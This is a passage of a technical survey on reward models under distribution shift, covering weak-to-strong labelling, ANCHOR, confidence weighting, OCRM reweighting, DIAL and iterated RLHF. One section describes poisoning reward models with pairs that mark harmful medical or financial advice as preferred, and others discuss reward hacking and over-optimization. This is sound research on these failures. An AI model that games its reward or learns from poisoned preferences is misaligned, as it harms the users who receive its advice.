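In the preference experiments, three Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion parameters labelled pairs for a 7-billion-parameter one. GPT-4o compared each model's answers with those from before DPO. The column headings give the data on which the labellers trained and then the data they labelled, and the figures are win rates:

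| Source of labels | Helpful, then harmless | Summaries, then human-like chat | Harmless, then harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the weak model's own score) | 59.8 | 57.5 | 59.8 |
| One labeller | 61.4 | 67.9 | 61.5 |
| Three labellers, equal weights | 62.7 | 68.1 | 61.4 |
| Three labellers, Bayesian method | 61.4 | 68.2 | 62.8 |
| RAVEN | 64.0 | 70.4 | 63.6 |
| True labels | 67.0 | 83.0 | 67.0 |

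RAVEN recovered 59% of the gap in the first column and 50% in the second. The 33% improvement claimed in the paper is the relative increase in this percentage over the best alternative. RAVEN's lead in win rate was 1.3 and 2.2 points. With 1,000 test pairs for harmlessness, a win rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so RAVEN's first place in all three columns is better evidence than any single margin.

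The shift seems to have done little harm. A student with one labeller scored 61.4 when the labeller had learned from helpfulness data and 61.5 when it had learned from harmlessness data. The first student had three times as much training data, which may have hidden some harm. The result is still surprising because Bai and colleagues had found that preference models trained mainly on helpfulness scored far below chance on harmlessness. The labellers' accuracy on the harmlessness pairs would show whether they avoided this problem or the student overcame it.

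The damage was clearer with images. When the labellers faced artificially corrupted photographs, the student did worse than its labeller for 11 of 19 types of corruption. On three datasets with natural shifts, such as images from a new hospital, average accuracy was 45.6% for the labeller, 49.7% for a student with equally weighted labellers, 51.5% with RAVEN and 81.2% with true labels. Jeon and colleagues tested the individual parts of RAVEN only on images. Learning the weights added 1.6 points over equal weighting, and starting with examples on which all labellers agreed added another 0.6.

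In text classification, a Llama student trained with RAVEN reached 71.1% accuracy on product reviews, close to the ceiling of 72.2%. On medical examination questions, RAVEN raised one student's accuracy from 25.7% to 26.5%. This small gain counts as recovering 43% of the gap because the ceiling was only 27.6%.

### Transfer between datasets with the same aim

Le and colleagues used three helpfulness datasets (Anthropic's helpfulness pairs, HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback) and three harmlessness datasets (Anthropic's harmlessness pairs, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL). They split each training set in half and trained a labeller, a reward model with 1 or 1.7 billion parameters, on the true labels of one half. They used it to label the other half, then trained an 8-billion-parameter student, also a reward model, on those labels. They tested each student on the dataset it was trained on and, without further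 training, on the other two datasets with the same aim.

They define three measures:

- **Weak-to-strong raw gain** is the student's accuracy minus the labeller's on the dataset they trained on.
- **Absolute out-of-distribution gain** is the same difference on another dataset.
- **Net transfer score** is the out-of-distribution gain minus any accuracy by which the student falls below the labeller on the original dataset.

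Le and colleagues trained a Llama student with SEAM, a method in which the strong model writes reasons and the weak model picks the label. The student scored 9.95 points above its labeller on Anthropic's helpfulness pairs but 15.67 points below it on HelpSteer3, the original dataset, for a net transfer score of −5.72.

Students that simply trained on the weak labels beat their labellers in 22 of 24 transfers, by 2.4 points on average over all 24. But beating a weak labeller does not make a reward model accurate. These are the accuracies of the same 8-billion-parameter Llama on Anthropic's helpfulness pairs after three kinds of training:

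| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Anthropic pairs, true labels | 72.6 |
| HelpSteer3, true labels | 61.0 |
| HelpSteer3, weak labels | 54.4 |

Changing the dataset lowered accuracy by 11.7 points, and replacing the true labels with weak ones lowered it by another 6.6, an unusually large loss from weak labels. Averaged over all the transfers, the student was 6.4 points less accurate than a model trained on the target's own true labels. With true labels from the original dataset, the gap was still 5.2 points, so better labels would remove less than a fifth of the average loss.

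The datasets differ in many ways, so the experiment cannot show which shift matters most. Preferred responses average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic's helpfulness set. Human annotators judged both sets, whereas GPT-4 judged UltraFeedback.

### ANCHOR

Le and colleagues suspect that training on one dataset overwrites general features that the strong model already had. Their remedy, ANCHOR, keeps a frozen copy of the starting model. Both copies read the same responses, and training penalises the average squared difference between the numbers their last layers compute for each response token:

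loss = preference loss + λ × difference from the frozen copy

This resembles the KL penalty in preference alignment, but it limits changes in the model's internal representations instead of its output probabilities. It made training about 14% slower in one typical run and adds no overhead once training is done.

The researchers compared ANCHOR with simple training on weak labels, SEAM, and a method that encourages confident predictions. ANCHOR was best or tied in 41 of 60 comparisons:

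| Measure | Comparisons | ANCHOR best or tied |
|---|---|---|
| Gain on the original dataset | 12 | 10 |
| Gain on another dataset | 24 | 13 |
| Net transfer score | 24 | 18 |

The second and third rows overlap heavily because the two measures are equal whenever the student does at least as well as its labeller on the original dataset. Six of ANCHOR's 24 out-of-distribution gains do not match the accuracies that the paper reports elsewhere, and using those accuracies would lower the count from 41 to 36. On average, ANCHOR raised accuracy on the other datasets by a modest but useful 0.9 points over simple training. This removed most of the loss from weak labels but almost none of the loss from changing datasets.

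Transfer was worst from HelpSteer3 to Anthropic's helpfulness pairs with Qwen, where the student trained with ANCHOR was 2.61 points less accurate than its labeller. The simply trained student was only 0.04 points less accurate there. ANCHOR still had the better net transfer score, because the simply trained student had also lost 3.06 points on HelpSteer3. Changing the strength of the penalty or the layer did not fix this. Even a Qwen student trained on true HelpSteer3 labels did worse than the weak labeller on Anthropic's pairs (58.4% against 59.4%), which suggests that the two datasets reflect partly different preferences.

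Performance gap recovered can be misleading when the labeller and the ceiling are almost equally accurate, as in the PKU-SafeRLHF results for Qwen. The labeller's accuracy was 87.97% and the ceiling's was 88.05%. That 0.08-point gap is equivalent to one pair in a test set of 1,222. ANCHOR's student reached 90.18%, so its gain of 2.21 points over the labeller appears as a recovery of about 2,700%.

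Simpler restraints also helped. For a Llama student trained on HelpSteer3, penalising changes in the parameters themselves improved results on UltraFeedback by 9.03 points, compared with 7.93 for ANCHOR. On Anthropic's pairs, it improved them by only 4.16 points, compared with 8.19 for ANCHOR. Le and colleagues had chosen ANCHOR's λ in this setting, though they used only accuracy on HelpSteer3 to choose it. The smallest of the three values they tried worked best, so an even weaker penalty might do better.

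ANCHOR also helped when the reward models had to pick the best of four responses to UltraFeedback prompts. The Llama model trained on HelpSteer3 succeeded 48.9% of the time with ANCHOR and 45.2% without it.

### Trusting only confident labels

A developer can also use the labeller's confidence. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, define it as

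confidence = 2 × ( σ(score of the preferred response − score of the other) − 0.5 )

A score difference of 0.1 gives a confidence of 0.05, while a difference of 3 gives 0.91. They either kept the 30% of pairs with the highest confidence or kept every pair and multiplied its DPO loss by the confidence. The figures below are averages over HH-RLHF's harmless pairs, its helpful pairs and both together. They show how often a separate reward model preferred the trained model's answer to the one from before DPO:

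| Labels | OPT, 125M labels for 1.3B | Qwen2.5, 0.5B labels for 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 65.7 | 60.4 |
| Weak, all pairs | 66.7 | 60.8 |
| Weak, most confident 30% | 70.0 | 66.9 |
| Weak, weighted by confidence | 71.8 | 72.7 |

Selecting confident pairs helped in both model families, though the results come from single runs. This does not show that the weak labels were better than the human ones, because the selection also removes pairs whose responses are almost equally good. Training on the human labels for the same 30% of pairs would separate the two effects.

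The labeller and student used pairs from the same dataset here, so these results do not show how well the method works on unfamiliar data. Afzali and colleagues came closer to testing this by changing the labeller's training mixture. When they raised the share of helpfulness pairs from half to 80%, the student's harmlessness score fell by 4.4 points with confidence weights (from 60.5 to 56.1) and by 4.9 points without them (from 57.1 to 52.2), so the weights gave almost no protection against the shift.

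A labeller's confidence depends on the standards it has learned. If a labeller trained on helpfulness scores instructions for breaking into an email account 3 points above a refusal, the wrong label gets a weight of 0.91. Filtering by confidence can remove close calls, but it can't detect that the labeller is applying the wrong standard.

### When a harmful preference spreads

Good preferences carried over only partly between the datasets that Le and colleagues used. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, found that a bad preference can spread much more completely when mainly the subject changes. They took two strong open reward models, based on Llama and Qwen models with 8 billion parameters, and trained each on 1,000 pairs of medical or financial advice with the harmful response marked as better. They then tested the models on seven other advice subjects, and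 on eight open-ended questions such as how to make money quickly. The figures are the percentages of pairs in which the reward model scored the harmful response higher:

| Reward model | Training pairs | Other advice subjects | General questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Medical | 86.0 | 16.9 |
| Llama | Financial | 97.3 | 36.9 |
| Qwen | Medical | 90.3 | 23.7 |
| Qwen | Financial | 95.1 | 51.0 |

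Before this training, the models preferred the harmful response in none of the advice pairs and about 1% of the general ones. After it, only the Qwen model with financial training preferred the harmful response in more than half of the general pairs, and only slightly more than half. All four models preferred the harmful response in most pairs for a general question about a husband, which resembles relationship advice, but in at most 13% of pairs for one about historical figures.

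The reward models may have generalized easily from one advice subject to another because the researchers built all the pairs the same way, with a plausible harmful answer and a sound one of similar length. A different language model wrote the test pairs, so the reward models are unlikely to have learned only one writer's style.

Harmful content seems to cause most of the effect. When Puri and Prakash trained the Llama model on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the politer one was marked as better, it preferred the harmful answer in 9.5% of the advice pairs and 0.1% of the general ones. The control is imperfect because the answers marked as better were also longer and more hedged.

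A developer who checked only the overall score on a standard test could choose a reward model that almost always prefers harmful advice. On RewardBench 2, which covers facts, mathematics, safety and other areas, the Llama model's overall score fell from 83.8 to 79.0 after the financial training and to 78.5 after the medical training. Both scores are still above the unmodified Qwen model's 77.9.

Training first moved the Llama model's final representations of sound and harmful responses closer together, shrinking the angle between them from 27.6° to about 4°. Politeness training had the same effect, but only training on the harmful pairs then reversed the model's preference. Most of the compression had happened after 10 of 63 training steps, when the model still preferred the sound response in more than 90% of pairs. ANCHOR penalises this kind of movement in the representations, so it might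 slow the reversal, but neither group tested it on harmful pairs.

Puri and Prakash did not train a policy with these reward models, so the danger to a language model is only a plausible inference. When they trained language models directly on the same pairs with DPO, the Llama model came to assign a higher per-token probability to the harmful response in about 70% of the advice pairs. But none of the DPO-trained models' 800 answers to the general questions was misaligned.

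## Reward models after the policy has changed

Preference data that match the policy at first can become out-of-distribution during training. In standard reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward model learns from pairs of responses that the policy generated before reinforcement learning began. Reinforcement learning then changes the policy's outputs, which can lead to the over-optimization described in the first section.

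Developers can collect new labels for the current policy's responses, much as in on-policy DPO, but they have to pay for them each time. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) reuses the old labels instead. Its method, OCRM, retrains the reward model with more weight on the old pairs that the current policy is likely to generate.

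### Why more data may not help

Suppose a policy writes emails to the professor about the late assignment. Half are short, 40% are medium and 10% are long. The professor likes medium emails best and long ones least. The reward model is so simple that it can learn only whether longer or shorter emails are better.

Of 1,000 pairs, about 580 contain emails of different lengths. The longer email wins in 400 of these, so the reward model learns that longer is better. Reinforcement learning then shifts the policy to 10% short, 40% medium and 50% long emails. In pairs from this new policy, the shorter email would win in 500 of every 580 that differ in length, so the reward model is right on only 14% of them. A million pairs from the original policy would have the same proportions as the first 1,000, so a reward model trained on them would make the same mistake.

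Ackermann and colleagues argue that, with unlimited data, standard training finds the reward model that best fits the original policy's responses. A different reward model usually fits the current policy's responses best, so standard training may never reach the best policy.

This problem arises only if the reward model is too simple to represent the judges' preferences. If it could score each length separately, it would learn the professor's full ranking from the old pairs and remain accurate however the policy changed. The assumption is reasonable because no real reward model captures human preferences exactly, but the size of the problem will vary between models.

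### One reweighting step

OCRM gives each old pair the weight

weight = (π(y⁺)/old(y⁺)) × (π(y⁻)/old(y⁻))

where π is the current policy and old is the policy that wrote the pairs. Unlike WPO's weight, this is a true importance weight. In the example, the ratios are 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for short emails, 0.4/0.4 = 1 for medium ones and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for long ones.

| Pair | Professor prefers | Old pairs | Weight | Weighted total |
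|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and medium | Medium | 400 | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 | 80 |
| Short and long | Short | 100 | 0.2 × 5 = 1 | 100 |
| Medium and long | Medium | 80 | 1 × 5 = 5 | 400 |

The shorter email now wins in 500 of the 580 weighted pairs. The retrained reward model therefore prefers shorter emails, which is right for 86% of the pairs the current policy would write, and no one has labelled anything new. It is now wrong about short and medium emails. That matters little while the policy writes few short ones, but a policy that trained on this reward model for long enough would end up writing only short emails. The correction is local, so the method has to repeat it:

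1. Train a reward model on the labelled pairs with equal weights.
2. Train the policy with PPO on 100,000 of its own responses.
3. Compute the weights of the old pairs under the current policy.
4. Retrain the reward model on the same pairs with these weights.
5. Continue training the policy with the new reward model, using the current policy as the new reference for the KL penalty. Then return to step 3.

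Strictly, the theory requires a new reward model after every policy update, which would take far too much computation. Even two retrainings lengthened one run from 549 to 653 minutes.

### Results on summaries and chat

Ackermann and colleagues tested OCRM on summaries of Reddit posts and on short chat requests from a dataset called AlpacaFarm. An 8-billion-parameter reward model replaced the human judges. It labelled the training pairs and also decided how often each policy's answer beat the dataset's reference answer. These are the win rates, with two retrainings for OCRM:

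| Task and model | Before | DPO | WPO | PPO | OCRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8 | 43.7 | 47.0 | 62.9 | 73.6 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1 | 64.8 | 64.5 | 47.3 | 75.4 |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5 | 70.3 | 71.5 | 64.9 | 79.8 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 31.6 | 76.1 | 77.1 | 80.5 | 89.6 |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.5 | 12.4 | 10.9 | 21.3 | 24.5 |
| Chat, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 39.3 | 67.6 | 64.5 | 66.1 | 69.5 |

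The 6.9-billion-parameter model used GRPO instead of PPO. OCRM did best in every row. Another baseline, RLP-SPG, samples new responses from the policy and labels them automatically, preferring answers whose meaning many samples share. It did worse than PPO on both summary models, which suggests that fresh responses are of little use without a good way to label them.

The gains over PPO on summaries range from 9 to 28 points. The largest gain is probably inflated, because that PPO run did much worse than DPO. On chat the gains are only about 3 points, from single runs. Only the first row averages several runs, with standard deviations of 2.7 points for PPO and 1.7 for OCRM. OCRM also raised the win rate on summaries from 57.0 to 70.4 when GPT-4.1 nano labelled the pairs and judged the answers instead, so the result does not depend on one particular judge.

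### How much the weights contribute

OCRM also changes how the policy trains. It moves the reference for the KL penalty, and it resets the optimizer and PPO's running estimate of expected reward. The researchers tested these changes separately on summaries with Pythia 1B, with one run each:

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6 |
| PPO with the optimizer and reward estimate reset | 60.0 |
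| PPO with the KL reference moved | 67.5 |
| OCRM, one retraining | 68.6 |
| OCRM, two retrainings | 71.7 |

Moving the reference accounts for about two thirds of the gain. The remaining 4.2 points are not much more than the variation between runs.

The weights were also almost equal. Importance weights for whole responses vary enormously, so the researchers raised them to the power 0.001. In the email example, this turns weights of 0.2 and 5 into 0.998 and 1.002, and the reward model would still prefer longer emails. A second adjustment limits each weight to 10 before applying the power, so no pair can count more than 0.23% above the normal weight. A pair's weight would fall to 0.9 only if the current policy were about 10⁴⁶ times less likely to write it than the original policy was. That is possible for long responses, but the power still removes most of the correction.

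In another set of runs, powers up to 30 times larger gave win rates between 70.0 and 74.3, with no clear trend. The usual setting gave 74.4 and PPO gave 64.4. The researchers did not report a run with a power of zero, which would retrain the reward model with equal weights, so we can't tell whether the weights helped in the language model experiments. The best evidence for the weights comes from a toy problem with two-dimensional actions and a tiny reward network, where the researchers used the full weights. The policy came close to the optimum after three rounds, while ordinary PPO stopped improving early.

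Later work by the same first author adds to the doubt. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, periodically moved the KL reference and never reweighted the old pairs. On the same summarization task, this raised Pythia 1B's win rate from 62.2 to 78.1, and those of two of three other models by 8 and 16 points. They attribute the gains to a change in the policy rather than in the reward model. With enough training after each move, they argue, the policy reaches a region where small changes in its parameters barely affect the reward, and where the reward model tends to be more accurate.

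*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports a much larger gain from OCRM with Pythia 1B, from 21.0 to 57.6 in a single run, but it describes OCRM as retraining on the policy's new responses, so the procedure may have differed. The paper's own method, which changes only the policy's training, reached 60.0 without OCRM and 62.3 with it.

### When old and new responses barely overlap

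Full weights would correct the reward model properly only if the old pairs include enough of what the policy now writes. Ackermann and colleagues prove that the weighted reward model's excess loss is at most the largest weight, W, times a term that shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of pairs. If W is ten times larger, the same guarantee therefore requires about a hundred times as many pairs.

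Suppose the original policy had written long emails only 0.1% of the time instead of 10%. A pair with a medium and a long email would have a weight of 500, but 1,000 pairs would contain an average of only 0.8 such pairs. As with the rare medical pairs in the first section, the correction would then depend on a single label or have no label to use. Flattening the weights would stop one label from dominating, but the reward model's scores for long emails would still depend mainly on what it learned from short and medium ones.

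OCRM also needs the original policy's probability for every response, which developers usually have only when they generated the pairs themselves. A classifier like DoRA's could in principle estimate the ratio instead, but the same lack of overlap would be a problem for it too.

### DIAL and matching features

In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, Wu and Choudhury (2025) present DIAL, a method that doesn't use probability ratios. It trains the reward model on labelled old pairs and unlabelled new responses so that the model's features, the internal numbers from which it computes a score, are similar for both.

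The model has two outputs, a reward and a score from a small network called the critic. Training alternates between two goals:

critic: maximise D = average critic score on old responses − average critic score on new responses

rest of the model: minimise preference loss on the old pairs + λ × D

A penalty keeps the critic's score from changing too steeply. With that limit, the largest possible D is the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that one set of points must move to match the other. If the old responses have feature values of 1, 2 and 3 and the new ones have 6, 7 and 8, the distance is 5. Importance weights are useless here because the two sets of values don't overlap, but the distance still gives a direction for moving the features during training.

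Under the accompanying theorem, the error on new responses is at most the error on old ones plus K/2 times the Wasserstein distance, where K limits how fast the reward can change. But that distance is between the responses themselves, which training cannot alter. Bringing their features together helps only if good new responses end up near good old ones. Wu and Choudhury acknowledge that the model could match new responses to the wrong old ones and still do well on the old pairs.

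Reinforcement learning makes this risk worse, because the new responses should be better on average. If half of the old responses are good and 90% of the new ones are, a reward model with perfectly matched features would give both groups the same distribution of scores, so many good new responses would have to score as low as bad old ones. A small λ limits this effect, and the experiments used 0.01.

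Most of the tests moved reward models between fixed datasets, such as from English to Korean. The reinforcement learning test used XSTest, a set of questions that a model should either answer or refuse. Some are harmless but sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. The researchers trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on 227 prompts. After each pass of PPO, they sampled one response per prompt and used DIAL to adapt the reward model to these responses. Over three runs, the policy was quicker to learn correct answers and refusals than with a fixed reward model, and it did better on held-out prompts.

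The paper shows this result only as curves, without numerical values. DIAL gave the reward model extra training after every pass, while the fixed reward model received none, so the experiment cannot show that matching the features caused the improvement. Deciding whether to refuse is also a much simpler task than judging the quality of an open-ended answer.

Newer methods use other signals from the policy. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) feeds the policy's hidden states into the reward model so that its scores can adjust as the policy changes. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) uses the reward model's own scores to sort new responses into good and bad examples, then trains the reward model on them. This could reinforce the reward model's existing mistakes, because no judge checks the new examples.

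### A bound on the total error

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, ask how far a policy's measured score can be from its true score. The score is the average reward minus the KL penalty, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. They split the possible error into three parts:

| Part | Cause | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The evaluation uses a limited number of prompts and responses | More prompts and more responses |
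| Reward shift | The reward model misjudges the policy's responses | A more accurate reward model or better coverage |
| KL clipping | Developers cap extreme log-ratios when they estimate the KL penalty | A higher cap, which increases the sampling error |

If the cap is 5, for example, a response with a log-ratio of 8 counts as 5. More evaluation data cannot remove that mismatch or reduce the reward-shift error.

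The reward-shift error is at most

C × (typical error of the reward model on its training distribution)

where the typical error is the root mean square. C, the coverage coefficient, measures how often the policy writes responses that are rare in the reward model's training data. It is the square root of the average squared importance weight. C is 1 if the policy writes exactly what the training data contain. In the email example it is

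√(0.1²/0.5 + 0.4²/0.4 + 0.5²/0.1) = 1.71

With a typical error of 0.1, the reward-shift error is at most 0.17. If long emails had made up only 0.1% of the original responses, C would be about 15.8 and the limit would be 1.58. A limit that high is uninformative, because an average reward between 0 and 1 cannot be wrong by more than 1.

Tang and colleagues also show that C is at most the product of a factor for prompt shift and a factor for response shift. In the first section's example, where coding made up 80% of the pairs but half of the users' questions, the prompt factor is 1.25. Preference shift has no factor of its own. The bound measures the reward model's error against the true reward. If the annotators rewarded the wrong thing, that error is already large on the training data and cannot be detected from the labels.

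For real language models, the bound is more useful as a qualitative guide than as a numerical estimate, because C is at least e^(KL/2), where KL is the policy's divergence from the distribution the responses came from. When KL is 10, C is at least 148, so the reward model's typical error would have to be below 0.007 for the bound to be under 1.

The bound suggests two ways to spend money on preference data. More pairs like the existing ones can make the reward model more accurate on its training distribution, while pairs closer to the current policy's responses reduce C. If half of the training responses come from the current policy, no importance weight can exceed 2, so C is at most √2, or about 1.41, however far the policy has moved. In the example with very few long emails, C would fall from 15.8 to 1.2. This helps only if the reward model also learns to judge the new mixture accurately.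 Tang and colleagues do not derive how many labels to buy for each purpose.

### When developers need fresh labels

Reweighting can use only existing judgments. It can help when the old pairs contain a reasonable number of responses like the current ones and the reward model's training gave them too little weight. It cannot help when the policy now scores well by using something absent from the old responses, such as a flattering closing line, or when the judges' standards have changed.

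A developer can check for these problems by having judges compare a few hundred pairs of responses from the current policy and counting how often the reward model agrees with them. With 400 pairs, the standard error of the agreement rate is at most 2.5 percentage points. If agreement has fallen close to chance, further training with that reward model is unlikely to help.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested the effect of regularly adding new preference labels. They trained a 410-million-parameter policy over four rounds. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, used in place of human judges, labelled pairs of the latest policy's responses to 1,000 prompts. They trained a much smaller reward model on these labels and used its scores to train the policy.

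In the first round, the true reward collapsed once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at such distances, even when the small reward model trained only on the latest pairs. Each round added the same number of pairs, so this improvement did not come from more data. Pooling the pairs from all rounds worked best, which suggests that old labels remain useful. The gains shrank after three rounds, and some over-optimization remained after the fourth.

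Neither Wolf and colleagues nor Ackermann and colleagues compared reweighting old labels with collecting new ones, so it is unclear how many new labels reweighting could replace. Ackermann and colleagues' OCRM continues from the current policy, whereas Wolf and colleagues got their most reliable results by returning to the original fine-tuned model in every round. Policies that had already over-optimized badly did not recover, even with a reward model trained on new labels.
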